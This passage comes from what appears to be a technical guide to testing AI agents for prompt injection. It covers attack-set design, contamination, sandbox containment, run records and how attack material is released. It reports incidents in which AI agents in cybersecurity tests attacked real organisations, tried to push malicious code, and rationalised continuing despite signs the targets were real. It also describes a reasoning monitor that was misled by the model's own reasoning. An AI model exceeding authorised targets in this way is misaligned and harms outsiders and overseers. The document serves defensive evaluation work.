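Fixed attack sets take few resources to run and give regression tests a stable target. If an agent resisted 195 of 200 attacks in March and resists only 150 of the same attacks in May, under the same conditions, something has probably got worse. Adaptive searches don't give such a direct comparison, because the attacker may have changed as well. But a steady score of 195 doesn't show that the agent is secure.

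Published attack sets also become outdated. Nasr and colleagues criticise testing defences with prompts that worked against earlier models. InjecAgent's payloads date from 2024, and they succeeded too rarely as fixed attacks in IterInject's tests to distinguish current models well. Once nearly every agent has an attack success rate close to zero, the set can still reveal a serious regression but can't show improvement.

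A low score on an old set has at least two possible causes. The model may have become better at ignoring hidden instructions in general, or its training data may have included the published payloads or close copies, which is known as contamination. The score alone can't distinguish them, and neither can IterInject's refined rates, because refinement produces stronger payloads as well as new ones. A better check is to write new payloads with the same goals, positions and style as the old ones. If the agent resists the old payloads but often obeys the new ones, the published score partly reflects the model's familiarity with the old payloads.

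Keeping attacks private slows contamination but makes the test harder to repeat. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* describes a public competition with more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, in which no model was immune. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers gave the full data to the UK's AI Security Institute and to CAISI in the United States, and gave AI developers the attacks on their own models. The public received only part of the data, so outside researchers can't rerun the full set. A developer that trained on its share could no longer use those attacks as an independent test.

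### Giving both numbers in one report

The simplest way to report both rates is to start each search with the fixed payload. IterInject did this on AgentDojo. Against DeepSeek, the benchmark's own payload succeeded in 168 of 510 cases, and refinement succeeded in another 76. The fixed rate is 32.9% and the adaptive rate is 47.8% (244/510). Both rates cover the same cases, so a difference in the tasks can't explain the gap of 15 percentage points.

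Comparisons between different sets of cases are less clear. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models in conversation, not as agents. Attackers' success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% over several turns against GPT-5.4, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% against Amazon's Nova Micro. An attacker with more turns should not do worse on the same task, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed. Cisco recommends a manual review before release when the single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. For an agent, that threshold would make more sense if both rates covered the same cases.

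The report should give the version of the fixed set, the attacker's details and the adaptive rate at several budgets, such as one, five and fifteen attempts. A team can run the fixed set with its other regression tests, and run the adaptive search before a release or after a change to the model or a defence. It can then add the attacks the search finds to the next version of the fixed set. Running the old and new versions side by side at least once shows how much of any change in the score comes from the added attacks.

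## Containing the test and documenting each run

Containment means limiting a test's effects to systems the tester has chosen. An adaptive search looks for payloads that work, so the tester has to choose those systems beforehand. If the library agent obeys a payload and emails out the address book, the harness can record the successful attack by capturing the message, but forwarding it would cause a data breach. In 2026, several organisations disclosed tests that had reached real people and companies.

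### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each incident, the model's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online.

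The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test, and AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

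AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led them to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. The prompt is only part of the explanation, since agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Neither count gives a rate that would apply to other tests. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. AISI's figures work out to nine of 43 runs for Claude Mythos 5 and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Resetting the test machines would not have removed these messages and accounts, because they were on somebody else's website.

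The faults also differ from an earlier one at OpenAI, whose models broke out of an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The Record calls the OpenAI incident a genuine escape, unlike the incidents at Irregular, where the connection was open from the start.

### How a false description spoils the result

A wrong statement about the environment also makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew the claim about what the models had believed. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

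To separate the two explanations, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

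The third model, an internal research prototype, stopped by itself during the incident once it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic restarted the prototype from the recording, it continued the attack in most runs, so its stopping during the incident may have been luck.

Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, but it might also have hidden the behaviour, which Anthropic's tests before release had missed. Testers can compromise by simulating the internet. Anthropic built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may be weak evidence of how they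 would treat real systems.

### Official guidance on test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, 2026. The publication defines a test harness to include the controls that constrain an agent as well as the tools that observe and evaluate it. By that definition, a harness with an unintended open connection is faulty, even if it scores every run correctly.

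The guidance covers tests of hacking ability and of cyber defence agents, especially where the agent has tools, credentials or network access. Many prompt injection tests also give the agent one or more of these. The table applies the main measures to the library agent.

| Measure | In the library test |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Before the first run, list the harm the agent could do with its browser, mailbox and network connection |
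| Limited permissions | Give it a test mailbox that can write only to other test mailboxes |
| Short-lived credentials | Use a password that expires with the run and that the tester can cancel earlier |
| Monitoring | Compare every connection with the list of permitted targets while the run is in progress |
| Tested shutdown | Practise cutting off the agent, and time how long it takes |

The Directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Anthropic incidents support the warning about prompts, because telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it. Built-in safeguards are often missing in such tests. Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block hacking so they could measure what the models could do.

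AISI's experience shows why monitoring and shutdown need separate tests. After its security team received an alert on July 28, AISI stopped every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its recorded incidents, one type that reads the reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. Checking network destinations against a target list can't fail this way because the check doesn't use the model's reasoning.

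AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of its work.

Three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published similar voluntary practices on October 16. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that a harness can adopt directly. The harness can send all necessary traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations, and place canaries (decoy items that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them) outside the permitted area. Before restarting an agent after a shutdown, operators should check that the monitors, logs,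 network limits and shutdown controls work.

The US definition of an incident covers significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so the definition excludes it. Yet if a payload makes the library agent attack a stranger's server, the stranger suffers the same harm as if the agent had acted by itself. A team that tests injections should therefore write an incident policy that covers both injected and uninstructed actions.

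### Harnesses that let live traffic through

A closed simulation can block internet access completely, but a harness that rewrites real web pages before they reach the agent has to let some traffic out. A list of permitted sites limits which sites the agent can visit, but not what it does there. For example, an agent may need to download software from GitHub, but GitHub is also where AISI's agents approached a project's maintainer.

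The harness therefore has to distinguish between reading and writing. A reasonable default for a live site is to forward requests that fetch a page and capture those that submit a form, post a message or change a file. Capturing writes also keeps the payload inside the test. Suppose the agent is editing a public wiki and the harness adds a hidden line to the page before the agent reads it. If the agent saves the page with that line still in it and the harness forwards the request, the payload ends up on the real site, where other people's agents can read it.

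Capturing a write instead of sending it creates another problem, because the agent still needs a response. As with default responses in a replay, an error might make the agent give up, while a false confirmation makes every later step depend on an event that never happened. For tasks with many writes, a test account on a copy of the service is usually better than a live site.

Reading can also cause harm. Opening a link can confirm a subscription, and an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Using invented data in the agent's mailbox and files removes most of this danger. The tester should also give fictional companies domain names that cannot belong to a real site, a protection Irregular's scenario lacked. The internet's naming rules reserve names ending in ".example" or ".test" for such purposes.

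The harness should stop all traffic if the gateway fails. If it fell back to a direct connection, a crash would disable the attack, the logging and the containment at once.

### The run record

People often discover faults in a harness months after the affected runs. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt" that lets customers check later whether their tests used a faulty configuration. The run record is such a receipt, with six fields in addition to the pinned versions and the trace.

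| Field | Entry for one library run | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | 2.3, with its digest | Did this run use the faulty version? |
| Effective network policy | Library site readable, email captured, all else blocked; tested at 09:58 | What could the agent reach? |
| Target list | The library's site and two test mailboxes | Did the agent contact anything else? |
| Model and safeguard settings | Model requested, model reported, effort level, filters on | Does the result apply to the product people use? |
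| Date and time | March 12, 2026, 10:00 to 10:07 | Did the run take place before the repair? |
| Evidence identifier | The stored trace's number and hash | Where is the evidence, and has it changed? |

Suppose the team learns in June that a settings change on March 10 made version 2.3 of the harness forward any email with two recipients instead of capturing it. Of the 4,000 archived runs, 900 used version 2.3, and 400 of those took place after the change. The network policy shows that 60 of the 400 had email switched on. The team can read 60 traces in a few days and tell the affected people what happened. Without a record of each run's version, date, and network policy, it would have to search all 4,000 traces for an event that the faulty harness may not have logged.

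The entry for effective internet access should come from a measurement, not from the run's settings. If Anthropic had searched its archive for runs whose settings allowed internet access, it could have missed every incident, because everyone believed the connection was closed. Before each run, a small program on the agent's machine can try to reach an address that the tester owns but has not permitted. If the connection succeeds, the run does not start.

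Anthropic's review shows how hard it is to reconstruct this information afterwards. Anthropic first used AI agents to search the transcripts, but they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It noticed the omission in August, while preparing material for the independent evaluator METR, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no other case as severe. If each record had included a measured network policy, Anthropic could have narrowed the search to runs with an open connection.

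Companies that buy tests from an outside evaluator depend on the evaluator's records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the public internet during tests in Irregular's environments. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which the company had already fixed. The Record notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been. The SC Media commentary recommends contracts that require an evaluator to report a serious fault in any system a customer's runs used, even if another customer's test revealed it. It also recommends adding a field to the test record for whether customers shared the infrastructure.

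Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop reached a similar conclusion about record-keeping from studying security incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's summary stresses keeping detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside suppliers.

### What another team needs to check a claim

A complete record is useful to outsiders only if the published claim is precise enough to compare with it. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when its author has fixed four elements before anyone reaches a verdict. For the claim "our agent resists prompt injection", they might look like this:

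| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The agent emails only people on the approved list, version 3 |
| Actions and period | Every email it sent in 400 attacked runs, September 1 to 14 |
| Records and their writers | The scaffold's trace, and the delivery log that the mail gateway writes |
| Decision rule | One email to anyone else disproves the claim; a complete gateway log without one supports it; otherwise the claim is undecidable |

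This rule suits a claim about every run, but a claim about a rate needs a statistical rule, such as requiring the upper end of the Wilson interval to be below 1%.

Zhao proves that the second writer is necessary. An agent might send only approved emails, or it might also send one to a stranger and leave it out of its log. If the agent's log is the only record, the evidence is identical in both cases, so no rule can reliably confirm that the agent sent only approved emails. The same reasoning applies to containment. A settings file can show that the tester meant to block the internet, but showing that no run went beyond the permitted targets requires a connection log that the agent can't alter.

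For claims based on a benchmark score, Zhao asks for the exact version of what was tested, a rerun with pinned software and a comparison with a trivial method on each data source. Zhao's example is a set of rules that flags agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The rerun reproduced the published output byte for byte. The rules were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. They scored 0.654 overall, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on the six sources. The trivial method, flagging every agent, scored 0.601 overall and beat the rules on two sources. The rerun therefore confirmed the calculation but did not show whether the rules would work elsewhere.

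*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* tries to measure how well the surviving evidence supports a claim. Its full design has eight properties, including whether a reader can recover the agent's actions and permissions, what the monitor could see, and whether the agent may have known it was being tested. The software released so far scores a simpler list of 12 fields. Four sets of superficially similar traces scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none of the scored traces met the conditions for replaying a decision with altered permissions or monitoring.

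The metric is at an early stage. The study ran no agents and used only existing traces, from one real evaluation framework and some generic files. It also tested the score as a condition for release, blocking a version with little logging at 0.542 and passing one with more at 0.667, but both versions were synthetic. The list of missing fields is probably more useful to a second team than the score, because a claim may depend on a single missing field.

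### Releasing the attack material

A second team can check a result most thoroughly if it has the payloads, rules, traces and scoring code. Publishing all of these lets outsiders find duplicate attacks, broken rules and wrong verdicts, but it may also give attackers working payloads and let developers train their models on the test.

The danger of releasing attack material depends on what is released. Old benchmark payloads rarely work on current models, so attackers gain little from another copy. A new payload that works against a product in use is more dangerous, mainly to that product's users. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks, they succeeded far more often against the original model than against others. An attacker program is riskier to release than its payloads because it can write new ones after the developer has blocked the old ones.

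| What the team releases | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, immediately | The whole result | Working attacks become public |
| Everything, after a repair | The whole result, but later | Users who haven't updated are still exposed |
| The harness with harmless sample payloads | Interception, delivery and scoring | Nobody can check the success rate |
| Redacted traces | Whether some verdicts fit the evidence | Redaction may remove the decisive detail |
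| Everything, to selected reviewers | The whole result, for a few people | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| A private test that others can submit agents to | How another agent scores | Outsiders can't inspect the attacks |

Anthropic combined two of these options. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations. It also gave METR broad access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. NIST runs something closer to a private test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a programme launched in July 2026 that evaluates models on non-public data.

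For most injection tests, the team can publish the harness, the scoring code and the outcome of every run from the start, and withhold dangerous payloads until the developer has had time to respond. If the team publishes a hash of the withheld file with the results, anyone who receives the file later can confirm that the payloads have not changed.
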